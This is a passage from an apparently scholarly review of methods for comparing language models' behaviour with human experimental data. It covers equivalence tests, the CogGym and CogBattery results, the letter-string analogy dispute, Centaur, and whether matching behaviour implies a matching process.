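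GPT-4's correlations were lower for 15 *megastudies*, large experiments that test many interventions at once, but were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One likely reason for the lower correlations is that interventions aimed at the same outcome often have similar effects, which are harder to rank than effects from unrelated studies.

GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the effects. Its predictions were about twice the real size, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the paper. Doubling every prediction doesn't change the correlation, so predictions can correlate at 0.85 with the real effects and still be badly wrong about how much an intervention achieves. Bickley also notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, which implies that their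 errors partly differed.

Halving every prediction would not be a safe correction elsewhere. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* used records of thousands of tests in which readers saw different versions of a news headline. GPT-4o-mini's predictions of how often people would click on each version recovered only 39% of the real effect, and halving them would have reduced that to about a fifth. The right correction depends on the task and the model, and finding it requires human data.

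Vivalt (2026), *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, provides the most recent direct evidence on effect size. Models forecast the effects in preregistered studies whose results first appeared in 2026, after the models' training or knowledge cut-off. The questions covered 889 effects from 39 papers, or 673 from 33 after screening. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations, and the models clearly beat forecasts of either no effect or the average effect in the other papers.

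The average error was larger, at 0.093, and the root mean squared error was 0.148 (mean squared error 0.0218), so most forecasts were close and a few missed by a lot. An error of 0.054 is small for an effect of 0.5 but about as large as an effect of 0.05.

### Why a non-significant difference does not show equality

In the worked example of 40 items, the model scores 85% and people score 80%. The simplest analysis gave a standard error of 0.055 for conclusions about new items of the same kind. The difference of 0.05 is therefore not significant, but this does not establish that the model performs at the human level.

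A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero. A non-significant result can mean that the difference is small or that the study was too imprecise to detect a large one. When there is a true difference, collecting fewer items makes a non-significant result more likely, so such a result does not by itself show that the answers are equal.

An *equivalence test* reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that any difference is small. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be small enough to ignore in practice. The researcher then checks whether the data rule out a difference above the margin in either direction, usually with two one-sided tests at the 5% level. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because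 each test leaves 5% outside it at one end.

Here the 90% interval is 0.05 ± 1.645 × 0.055, or −0.04 to 0.14. With a margin of 0.05, equivalence would require the whole interval to lie between −0.05 and 0.05. It extends well past the upper limit and includes zero, so the data show neither a difference nor equivalence.

The two tests answer separate questions, and their results can combine in any way:

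| 90% interval (margin of 0.05) | Different from zero? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.04 to 0.14 | Not shown | Not shown |
| −0.02 to 0.03 | Not shown | Yes |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.08 to 0.14 | Yes | No |

In the third row the difference is real but too small to matter by the researcher's own standard.

Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. Even if the observed difference were exactly zero, the standard error would have to be below 0.05/1.645 = 0.030. With the same 100 people, the paired analysis from the worked example would need about 60 items to reach that. A study of that size would pass only if the observed difference happened to be very close to zero. If the model and people truly were equal, a study would need more than 300 items to have an 80% chance of passing.

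### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on the purpose of the comparison, and no formula supplies it. In the jar task, people's effect was 35 percentage points, so a model whose effect is within five points of that behaves much as they do. A margin of five points would be useless for an effect of three points, since a model with no effect could pass.

Variation between groups of people helps show whether a margin is reasonable. If new samples of people typically differ from the original by four points, many of them would fail a margin of two. A margin of ten would accept models that are plainly unlike people if human samples typically differ by only one point. The human samples need to be large enough that their differences reflect more than sampling error.

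The researcher should fix the margin before seeing the results. In the example, a margin of 0.15 would lead to a finding of equivalence, and someone who has seen the interval can easily think of a reason to choose it. To support a claim that a model shows the same effect as people, the test should compare the effects rather than overall accuracy. Given enough data, Model P in the four-item example would pass an equivalence test of overall accuracy at any margin, even though its effect is in the wrong direction.

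### The human reliability ceiling

A correlation between a model and people also needs a benchmark, because human averages contain sampling error that even a perfect model could not predict, especially when only a few people answered each item. The usual benchmark is the *human reliability ceiling*. To estimate it, the researcher randomly splits the participants in half, averages each half's answers to each item, and correlates the two sets of averages. Wu and colleagues repeated this over 100 random splits.

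Half a sample gives noisier averages than the whole, so the correlation between halves is too low a benchmark for a model that a researcher compares with everyone. The *Spearman–Brown* formula corrects for this:

*r*(full) = 2*r*/(1 + *r*)

To see why, suppose that the true item averages have a variance of *V* and that sampling error adds *N* to the variance of each half's averages. The correlation between halves, *r*, is then *V*/(*V* + *N*). Doubling the sample halves the error variance, so the correlation becomes *V*/(*V* + *N*/2), which equals 2*r*/(1 + *r*). If the halves correlate at 0.80, two full-sized samples should correlate at 1.6/1.8 = 0.89. In R² terms, the benchmark rises from 0.64 to 0.79.

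"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading name, because a model can score above it. The corrected value estimates how well a second human sample of the same size would match the first, and that second sample has its own sampling error. A model that predicted the true averages exactly would have no such error, and in this example its R² would be 0.89, above the human benchmark of 0.79. A model that exceeds the ceiling may therefore predict averages very well without being more humanlike than people are.

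The ceiling also assumes that both halves took the same study. New people who are recruited later and use a different web page will usually match the original answers less closely than the two halves of the original sample matched each other.

### How well the models in CogGym fit

The broadest results with such a benchmark come from CogGym, in which Wu and colleagues tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 experiments from 100 papers, with ten runs per item. For ratings, they correlated the model's average rating of each item with people's average rating. For choices, they correlated the share of runs that picked each option with the share of people who picked it. They squared these correlations and averaged them over experiments.

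| | Text | Image | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| R²: random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| R²: average over all models | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| R²: best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| R²: human ceiling | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Distribution distance: best model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Distribution distance: one half of the people from the other | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Random answers score above zero because squared correlations can't be negative. The distances are calculated from the distributions that models stated, and would be larger if calculated from repeated runs.

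Wu and colleagues could estimate a human ceiling only for experiments with enough individual answers, which left 179 for the models. On those, the best R² was 0.60 for text (Grok 4.3), 0.53 for images and 0.23 for video (both Gemini 3.1 Pro). The 0.23 is hard to reconcile with Gemini's overall video R² of 0.43. If all 85 video experiments counted equally, Gemini would need an R² of about 0.97 on the 23 left out to average 0.43, which is higher than the human ceiling of 0.92. The 0.23 is the safer figure to compare with that ceiling.

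Averages also hide how much the fit varies. Gemini fitted some experiments almost perfectly and others hardly at all, even within one paper. Its fit was weakest on physical reasoning, with an average R² of 0.33 on images and 0.24 on video. In one image experiment, people had to match an object under a cloth to one of two uncovered objects, a bicycle or a table. Of 29 people, 97% chose the bicycle. Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose the table in all ten runs, apparently because they mistook the outline of the cloth for the shape of the object.

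Training on human data did not guarantee a better fit. Centaur, a Llama 3.1 70B base model fine-tuned on the results of psychology experiments, reached 0.42 on text, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 70B.

### Whether noisy data explain the gap

Low fit could also come from unreliable human data or from mistakes in converting the experiments. Wu and colleagues repeated 15 experiments with new participants, which addresses both possibilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the original averages with an R² of 0.62, compared with 0.84 for the new participants. The 0.84 is a more realistic benchmark than the split-half ceiling because the new participants used CogGym's own version of each experiment.

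The mean gap of 0.22 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.36, based on 15 pairs of scores. Two video experiments account for about two fifths of the total gap. Gemini scored 0.21 and 0.15 in these, while the new participants scored 0.92 and 0.82. The median gap across all the experiments is 0.12. The check makes it unlikely that bad data explain the low fit in general, but in a typical experiment the model was closer to a new human sample than the headline figures suggest.

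### Whether the models are too good to match

A model that outperforms people will fit their answers poorly because it avoids their mistakes. Wu and colleagues argue that this does not explain their results, citing accuracy scores in the original papers. People averaged 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.73, a difference that was not significant (p = .46). Gemini also fitted people's answers better in the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs (*r* = 0.72). If superior ability were causing the poor fit, one would expect a worse fit in those experiments.

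Only 11 of the 258 experiments, about 4%, had accuracy scores. The p-value implies a 90% interval of about −0.08 to 0.20 for people's advantage over Gemini. This makes it unlikely that Gemini is much more accurate than people on experiments like these, which is what the argument depends on, but it does not show that the two are equally accurate. The correlation of 0.72 is less certain, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.93.

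For most of the other experiments, the argument is that questions such as how much blame someone deserves have no correct answer, so a model cannot be more accurate than people. It can still apply a stricter rule than people do. In one item, Fred says that his new laptop cost $51, and participants rate how likely various prices are. The 66 people put only about 19% on exactly $51 and spread the rest over prices such as $500 and $1,000, presumably because laptops rarely cost so little. Gemini put 100% on $51 in every run. Taking Fred literally is defensible, and R² cannot show whether it counts as misunderstanding him or as following a different convention.

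### Newer models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since April 2026. These would probably beat CogGym's best scores, but it is hard to predict by how much. Among open-weight models, fit on text rose with the number of parameters (*r* = 0.81 between R² and the logarithm of model size). Once Wu and colleagues accounted for size, a later release date predicted a better R² only on video, by 0.026 a year. The developers of the leading closed models do not publish model sizes, so researchers cannot use the trend with size to predict those models' scores and would have to test them on the same experiments.

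## Testing whether equal scores come from the same process

As in the jar task, a new condition can reveal that the same answers come from different processes. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Hans could do this even when his trainer was absent. But the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer, or if Hans could not see the questioner's face. The horse was using the questioner's expressions to tell when to stop tapping.

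Researchers can compare a language model with people on which errors they make, which items they get wrong most often, and how their answers change when the wording or the rules change. They can also check whether the model is more confident when it is right and whether it works longer on the items that take people longer. A clear mismatch on any of these suggests that the processes differ, provided that people and the model did the same task.

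### Which errors, and on which items

If a person and a model each get 80% of the items right and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%. They will therefore agree on 68% by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond that level:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they actually agree on 84% of items, κ = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same items. Calculating κ for pairs of people gives a benchmark.

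Kappa can be high because some items are hard for everybody, so it also matters which wrong answers models and people give. Hagendorff and colleagues sorted wrong answers by type in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, the published version of their puzzle study. In one puzzle, a colony that doubles every day reaches full size in 60 days, and the question is when it was half that size. The right answer is 59 days, and the tempting one is 30. Most answers from the earliest and smallest models were neither. GPT-1, for example, answered "a lot". An accuracy score counts both "30 days" and "a lot" as wrong, though only the first resembles a typical human mistake.

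Researchers can also compare what makes items harder for models and for people. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) used the four-card task that GPT-3 failed when Binz and Schulz reordered the cards. People, Chinchilla, PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5 all did better when the rule described a realistic situation than when it was arbitrary. But two of the larger models also beat chance on the arbitrary rules, while even the slower, more careful people did not.

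Other features make items harder for models for reasons that don't obviously apply to people. Mitchell describes a study in which GPT-4 made more errors when the correct output was an unusual string of text, although the task was otherwise equivalent. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives the example of adding large numbers. A model reads numbers as tokens of several digits, and grouping the digits from the right instead of the left can greatly improve its arithmetic. If accuracy depends on the grouping for a model but not for people, equal average scores do not come from the same process. Voudouris and colleagues also warn that a researcher who did not know about tokens might wrongly conclude that the model cannot add.

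A right answer can also come from the wrong rule. In the grid puzzles that Mitchell's group gave to people and models, the models received each colour as a number, such as 8 for light blue. Some of the models' stated rules were about these numbers, which people looking at colours could not have used. In one puzzle, o3 stated an incorrect rule that produced the right grid. The stated rules nearly always fitted the grids the models produced, right or wrong, which is some evidence that the rules reflected how the models reached their answers.

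### CogBattery

Hou and colleagues used CogBattery to make the broadest comparison of errors. They tested 54 open-weight models from 23 families, with between 0.36 billion and 141 billion parameters. The 13 tasks cover working memory, control of attention, memory for words and stories, reasoning about other minds, and confidence. Every model ran at temperature zero and answered each question once. Only three reasoned before answering. The human data came from earlier studies of the same tasks.

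In the 2-back task, which asks whether each letter matches the one two steps back, some non-matching letters are *lures* that match a recent letter at a different distance. Both people and models wrongly answered "match" more often for lures than for ordinary non-matching letters. But the models answered "match" for 33% of the ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. Of the 54 models, 39 made this error more often than people did. Sixteen models gave almost the same answer every time, but leaving them out only reduced the average excess from 26 to 24 percentage points. A study that checked only the direction of the lure effect would miss this difference and conclude that the models behave like people.

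People also distinguished real matches from lures much better, answering "match" 37 percentage points more often for real matches than for lures, compared with 5 points for the models. People's errors fit a memory that keeps the letters but sometimes confuses their positions. The models' errors look more like a general tendency to answer "match" that is slightly stronger when a letter has been repeated recently.

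| Task and measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 2-back: "match" for ordinary non-matching letters | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Stroop: accuracy when word and colour agree | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Stroop: accuracy when they conflict | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Digit span: three digits repeated backwards | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Word list: words recalled on the first trial, out of 16 | 7.2 | 13.5 |
| Word list: unlisted words "recognised" | 0.04 | 0.28 |
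| False memory: related but unseen words accepted | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| False belief: accuracy on the main questions | 0.98 | 0.77 |

In the Stroop task, conflict between the word and the colour lowered accuracy by 5 points for people and 37 for models. On the conflicting items, the models answered with the word itself 38% of the time, and these answers made up over four fifths of their errors. The usual explanation for the human effect is that reading is so practised that it interferes with naming the ink colour. That can't explain the models' errors, because the models read the colour as a written label too. They may have confused which of the two words to report.

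The word-list task shows another difference in process. People recalled about 1.5 more words with each repetition of the list. The models recalled most of the list the first time and did not improve. The list stayed in the text throughout, so the models did not have to learn it.

Some models may not have been doing the tasks at all, so Hou and colleagues repeated the comparisons with only the models that reached a minimum level of performance. On the 2-back task, 32 models reached it, and their excess of false alarms was just as large. But the minimum was low, since 19 of the 32 scored below 60% when matches and non-matches counted equally, and guessing would give 50%.

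Only some of the differences were smaller in larger models. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the extra effect of Stroop conflict fell to 4 points, which could not be distinguished from zero, but the excess of 2-back false alarms was 35 points. None of these nine models ever responded to a "no-go" signal, a colour that tells the participant to do nothing, whereas people responded to 21% of these signals.

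Hou and colleagues also tested whether models' scores correlate across tasks that psychologists group together, such as tests of working memory. Scores on working-memory tasks correlated at 0.32 on average in one human sample and at 0.08 across the models. A model's scores on tasks from the same group helped little in predicting its score on another task, and 15% of random groupings of the same sizes did at least as well. The main pattern in the scores was a general factor that correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. However, the overall difference in how strongly the tasks grouped was too uncertain to establish that people's and models' abilities are organised differently.

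No people took the text versions, so some of the differences may come from the adaptations. Hou and colleagues did not test closed models, which include most of the strongest systems, and they did not check whether the models had seen the materials in training. The three models that reasoned before answering were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, yet they were the only ones that separated 2-back matches from lures better than people did. The errors in the table are therefore good evidence about open models that answer immediately, but weak evidence about frontier models that reason first.

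### When a model does a different task

An unusual pattern of errors can also mean that a model has misunderstood the instructions. Gong and colleagues attributed models' poor n-back scores to limited working memory, and Hu and Lewis tested whether misunderstanding could explain them instead. They asked models to name the two letters they were comparing before answering, so that they could see which letter a model had looked up when it answered wrongly.

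Qwen 1.5 14B named the right letter only 9% of the time in the 2-back task. It almost always named the letter one step back, so it was doing a 1-back task nearly perfectly. Hu and Lewis then gave it short practice sequences with feedback, as an experimenter would with a person, but in ten attempts it never got two answers in a row right.

Gemma 2 27B, which scored about as well as GPT-3.5, made a different mistake. It usually began with the correct task but drifted towards 1-back about halfway through the 24 letters. Hu and Lewis tested whether its own errors were causing the drift by putting 1-back answers into its earlier replies. The more they added, the more it continued with 1-back.

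Llama 3.1 70B found the right letter 99% of the time in 2-back and 93% in 3-back. Its accuracy then declined gradually to 57% in 10-back, with no sharp limit at three letters. Its "same" or "different" answers in 10-back were right 72% of the time, but this is less informative, because always saying "different" would have scored 67%.

These results remove most of the support for the claim that weak models share people's memory limit, but they don't explain CogBattery's false alarms. A model doing 1-back would mostly answer "match" for lures rather than for ordinary letters.

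### Whether confidence tracks correctness

People are usually more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. The AUC, used earlier for grammatical sentences, can measure this as the chance that a correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. If a model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, its average confidence matches its accuracy, but its AUC is 0.5 because it reports the same confidence for right and wrong answers.

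CogBattery included two-option general-knowledge questions in French, with a confidence rating. Models got 66% right and reported an average confidence of 86%, while people got 72% right and reported 79%. The AUC was 0.57 for the models and 0.71 for people, and 47 of the 54 models had a lower AUC than people.

Hou and colleagues then looked at the probabilities that the models gave to the two options. For the 41 models with enough usable probabilities, these had an AUC of 0.76, slightly above the human value. The probabilities therefore contained good information about which answers were right, but the models' stated confidence did not reflect it. Within a model, stated confidence and these probabilities correlated only weakly (a median of 0.16). Researchers could reach opposite conclusions about whether models are like people, depending on which of the two measures they used.

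In another task, models bet one or two sweets on each answer. Thirty-seven of the 54 always bet the same amount. Gemma 3 27B was right 87% of the time but always made the lower bet, which could look like extreme caution. Hou and colleagues retested 51 models with the bets labelled A and B, swapping which letter stood for the lower bet. Thirty models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, and only seven mostly chose the same amount. For most models, the bet reflected a preference for a label rather than confidence.

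### The dispute about analogies

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change, such as abcd to abce, and has to change another in the same way. For ijkl, most people answer ijkm. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most types of these problems. It also did well on three other kinds of analogy, and they concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

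The alphabet appears in order many times in any large collection of text, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar sequences instead of a general rule. Hodel and West (2023) tested this in *Response* by scrambling the alphabet and using larger steps between letters, and GPT-3 did much worse.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reports the fullest set of these tests. Lewis and Mitchell reordered between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced it with symbols, and gave the problems to 263 people and three GPT models. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed about the same for every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell, most steeply with symbols. Averaged over all alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. On the most complex problems, people and models did poorly with any alphabet.

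Lewis and Mitchell also altered Webb's digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of numbers with one cell missing. In the original problems, the missing cell is always at the bottom right.

| Correct answers | Original | Missing cell moved | Digits replaced by symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

Both models beat people on the original problems but did far worse than people when the missing cell was moved. GPT-4 correctly identified where the missing cell was, so it had understood the layout. In the original problems, the answer comes at the end of the text, which favours a program that continues text. But replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to the models' performance, which is hard to explain if they were only recalling familiar number patterns.

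In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that the models had failed at counting rather than analogy, because a scrambled alphabet requires the solver to work out each letter's position and language models are known to be bad at counting. They gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it used code to look up the letters' positions, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's (p = .50). Without code, it did much worse than people.

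This is good evidence that counting was one obstacle. But with only 60 problems for each step size, the comparison could have missed a sizeable difference from people. Counting also may not be the whole explanation, because Lewis and Mitchell had checked that their models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet, and some of the problems require little more than that.

Webb and colleagues also compared GPT-4's errors with people's. Many problems allow more than one valid rule. If xklyw becomes xylkw, the intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the scrambled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters also works. Such alternative rules accounted for 46% of GPT-4's errors and 39% of people's in Lewis and Mitchell's study. The similarity is weak evidence of a shared process, because GPT-4 made only 50 errors, so the true share could be anywhere from about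 32% to 61%. Most of GPT-4's alternative-rule errors (16 of 23) also came from one type of problem, repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, and GPT-4 got all 20 of those problems wrong.

Webb and colleagues acknowledge that people don't write code to find a letter's place in a list. Their argument is therefore about ability, and it does not show that GPT-4 solved the problems as people do.

*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five newer models on Webb's scrambled-alphabet problems, with 600 problems for each step size.

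| Correct answers | One step between letters | Two steps between letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People, in Webb's study | | 51.5% |

GPT-5.4's scores leave little doubt that language models can do this task, so the failures that Lewis and Mitchell found were limitations of particular models, not of language models in general. However, Long and colleagues used only one scrambled alphabet, which was already public, so the problems could have been in the training data. Webb and colleagues had ruled this out for GPT-4 by testing a second alphabet.

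However, the retest suggests that the models do not perform like people. GPT-5.4 is almost always right on problems that people get wrong about half the time, while GLM-5.3 scores well below people. When the letters were two steps apart, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3 solved only 3% and 7% of the sequence-repair problems, the same type that GPT-4 failed. Long and colleagues counted only the intended answer as correct, so in some of these failures the models may have applied a different rule rather than failed to find one.

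### Changing the wording or the context

A model that works as people do should ignore the same irrelevant changes that people ignore. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jang and colleagues had people and models rate how natural sentences sounded. With no picture, GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with people's. When a picture came before the sentence, models' ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, while people's hardly changed. People's ratings do move towards the middle after they read a passage of text. Jang and colleagues suggest that people can easily disregard a picture when judging a sentence, whereas a model processes it as part of the context.

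Other changes should affect the answer greatly. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) altered a few words in each of 30 short descriptions of good and bad deeds so that the meaning changed. For example, "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". They asked 374 people to rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions, ten times each.

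People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.9 to 0.5, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.9 to −3.8. GPT-4o-mini also gave almost the same high rating to a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners and one to free "rightfully convicted" prisoners, while people's average fell from 2.6 for the first to −1.4 for the second.

| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, altered wording | Average change in rating |
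|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

The near-perfect correlations in the first column are less impressive than they look, because people's average rating of every original item was either below −1.9 or above 2.3. A rater who gave every good deed one rating and every bad deed another would also have correlated with people at 0.99. The altered deeds were often odd, and people's average ratings of them were mostly closer to the middle, where high correlations are harder to achieve. The fall in correlation therefore exaggerates how much the models got worse. The average change in rating is better evidence, and it shows that all four models reacted too little to the new meaning.

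### Centaur

The last model in that table, Centaur, is the most ambitious attempt to build a general model of human behaviour. Binz and colleagues made it in 2025 by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on about ten million responses from people in 160 experiments. They say it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

They based their case for Centaur on its predictions. They reported that it predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing psychological models did, and that it generalised to new cover stories, altered tasks and new domains. The gains from fine-tuning on human data that Binz and colleagues reported in 2026 also support this case.

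Schröder and colleagues' results are a counterexample to the word "any". Centaur changed its ratings a little over half as much as people did, and it did no better than Llama, so the fine-tuning seems to have made no difference on this task. The evidence is less decisive for Centaur than for the GPT models because the correlation between its original and altered ratings (0.83) was not significantly higher than people's (0.54) after correction for multiple tests. However, a second analysis found that its ratings changed differently from people's (p = .003).

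In Wu and colleagues' CogGym results, Centaur also scored below the instruction-tuned Llama (0.42 against 0.48 on text). But Centaur was fine-tuned from the base version of Llama, which was not trained to follow instructions, so its low score may partly reflect trouble with CogGym's answer format. Both scores are also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.03 each. Testing the base Llama on CogGym would show what Centaur's fine-tuning added.

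None of these tests directly addresses how Centaur produces its answers, but a critique by Bowers and colleagues does. According to Schröder and colleagues' summary, Bowers and colleagues argue that Centaur had not faced difficult tests, that it lacks the limits of human cognition and so can behave in ways no person would, and that nobody knows how to extract a psychological theory from it. Answering the first objection requires more experiments of the kind described here. The second is a more serious problem for the claim that Centaur and people use the same process, because a model without people's memory limits must be reproducing the effects of those limits in some other way. The third matters less to someone who only wants predictions.

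### Reasoning length and response time

Psychologists have long used people's response times to study the steps behind an answer. A model's response time also depends on its hardware, so researchers instead count the tokens it writes while reasoning.

De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that models wrote longer reasoning on the problems that took people longer. This was true both across tasks and across items within a task. The published study covered seven tasks, including arithmetic, logic and abstract puzzles. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that reasoning length correlated with people's average response times at between 0.34 and 0.89, so it accounted for 12% to 79% of the variation in those times, depending on the task.

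This correlation provides evidence that accuracy cannot. We would not expect a model that was recalling memorised answers to write more on the problems that people find harder. The correlation therefore makes memorisation less likely, but it leaves many other explanations open.

Two programs' response times can correlate even when the programs use different methods. Suppose one program adds numbers column by column and another counts upwards one at a time. Both take longer on 4,812 + 3,967 than on 12 + 9, so their times will correlate over a mixed set of sums. A researcher could tell them apart by comparing 100 + 100 with 900 + 900. The column program takes almost the same number of steps for both, but the counting program takes nine times as many for the larger sum.

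Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, object that de Varda and colleagues relied on correlations of this kind to conclude that models and people reason alike. In replies cited by *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), de Varda and colleagues answered that the length of the written reasoning captures important aspects of a problem's complexity, and that its length can be informative even if the reasoning is not a faithful record of the computation. One of the researchers told the McGovern Institute at MIT that the written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. This is a reasonable defence of using reasoning length to measure difficulty, but it also means that we cannot assume the written steps produced the answer, let alone that a person would take the same steps.

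Later studies have begun to control for simpler explanations. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people and models chose between possible explanations of a situation. People took longer on longer items (*r* = 0.67), partly because there was more to read. After the researchers removed the part of human response times and model reasoning length that item length could predict, the two were still clearly correlated for one model, GPT-OSS-120B (p < .001), so reading time does not fully explain the match.

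*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* tested whether the match between reasoning length and human effort depends on how much reasoning a model is allowed to do. In two GPT-OSS models, changing the reasoning budget did not change how close the match was. This suggests that the match is not specific to one budget setting, though both models belong to the same family.

The match does not extend to every kind of task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 items built from invented words and averaged each model's reasoning length over three runs. OpenAI's o4-mini reasoned at greater length on the items that took people longer, but the study found no general correspondence across models. Harder arithmetic and logic problems usually take more written steps, whoever solves them. Invented words offer few such steps, so their difficulty for people probably depends on things like sound and spelling, which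 a model may process quite differently.

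## What matching behaviour can and cannot prove

Differences between a model and people in their error patterns, responses to rewording or reasoning lengths can be evidence that they don't use the same process. Similarities in these measures can make a shared process more plausible but never prove it, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation.

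### Two ways to add

Suppose two programs add single-digit numbers. One starts at the first number and counts up by ones, so for 7 + 2 it goes 8, 9. The other looks up the answer in a table of all 100 sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell the programs apart, even after trying every sum.

Other observations can distinguish a program that counts up from the first number from one that looks up the answer in a table. Counting takes two steps for 7 + 2 and seven for 2 + 7, while a look-up takes one step for either. A fault in one table entry makes one sum wrong, but if the counting program skips from 8 to 10, it gets 45 of the 100 sums wrong, each by one. For example, it answers 12 to 2 + 9 but still gets 9 + 2 right, because it starts counting from 9.

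A programmer could still make the table program pass as the counting program by adding a delay as long as the counting would have taken, writing the 45 wrong answers into the table, and extending the table whenever someone tried larger numbers. For any finite set of observations, there is a table that matches all of them.

Harnad, a cognitive scientist, describes a classroom demonstration by his teacher D. O. Hebb. Hebb gave students two numbers, such as 7 and 2, and reminded them that their response would depend on whether someone had earlier told them to subtract, add or multiply. He meant this to show that thinking is more than a collection of learned responses. But Harnad notes that answering 5 to "subtract, 7, 2" could still be one entry in a memorised list.

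These rival explanations can fit the results only by adding, after the fact, what the other explanation predicted. One skipped number accounts for all 45 errors, whereas the table needs 45 separate changes that nobody would have thought to make beforehand. Psychologists have used the same reasoning on children's subtraction. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will answer 45 to 52 − 17 and 43 to 61 − 24. A single faulty rule explains both answers and predicts the next one. *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, describes how Brown and colleagues used detailed rules of this kind to explain what had looked like random, silly mistakes. They worked from the errors alone, without timing the children or asking them to think aloud.

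### Weak and strong equivalence

Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), calls a theory *weakly equivalent* to people if it reproduces only the answers they give in a laboratory, and *strongly equivalent* if it also reproduces how they reach those answers. Weak equivalence is close to behavioural equivalence, and strong equivalence is close to process equivalence.

Strong equivalence is very demanding, because a method depends on the basic operations that carry it out. Two programs might both "look up 7 + 2", but one might go straight to the right entry while the other reads through the table from the top. Pylyshyn calls a system's basic operations its *functional architecture*. In his 1984 chapter, he describes several ways to investigate it, such as looking for intermediate steps and comparing response times, but warns that no single one guarantees the right answer.

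Saul Sternberg's experiments on memory in the 1960s show what response times can add. People memorised a few letters and then judged whether a new letter was among them. Each extra letter in the list added the same time to a "yes" as to a "no", which suggests that people check the letters one by one and continue to the end even after finding a match. If they stopped at a match, they would check only about half the list on average before a "yes", so each extra letter would add about half as much time to a "yes" as to a "no". The accuracy of their answers could not have revealed this. The response times did not settle the question, though, because a search that checks all the letters at once, but more slowly when there are more of them, can produce the same times.

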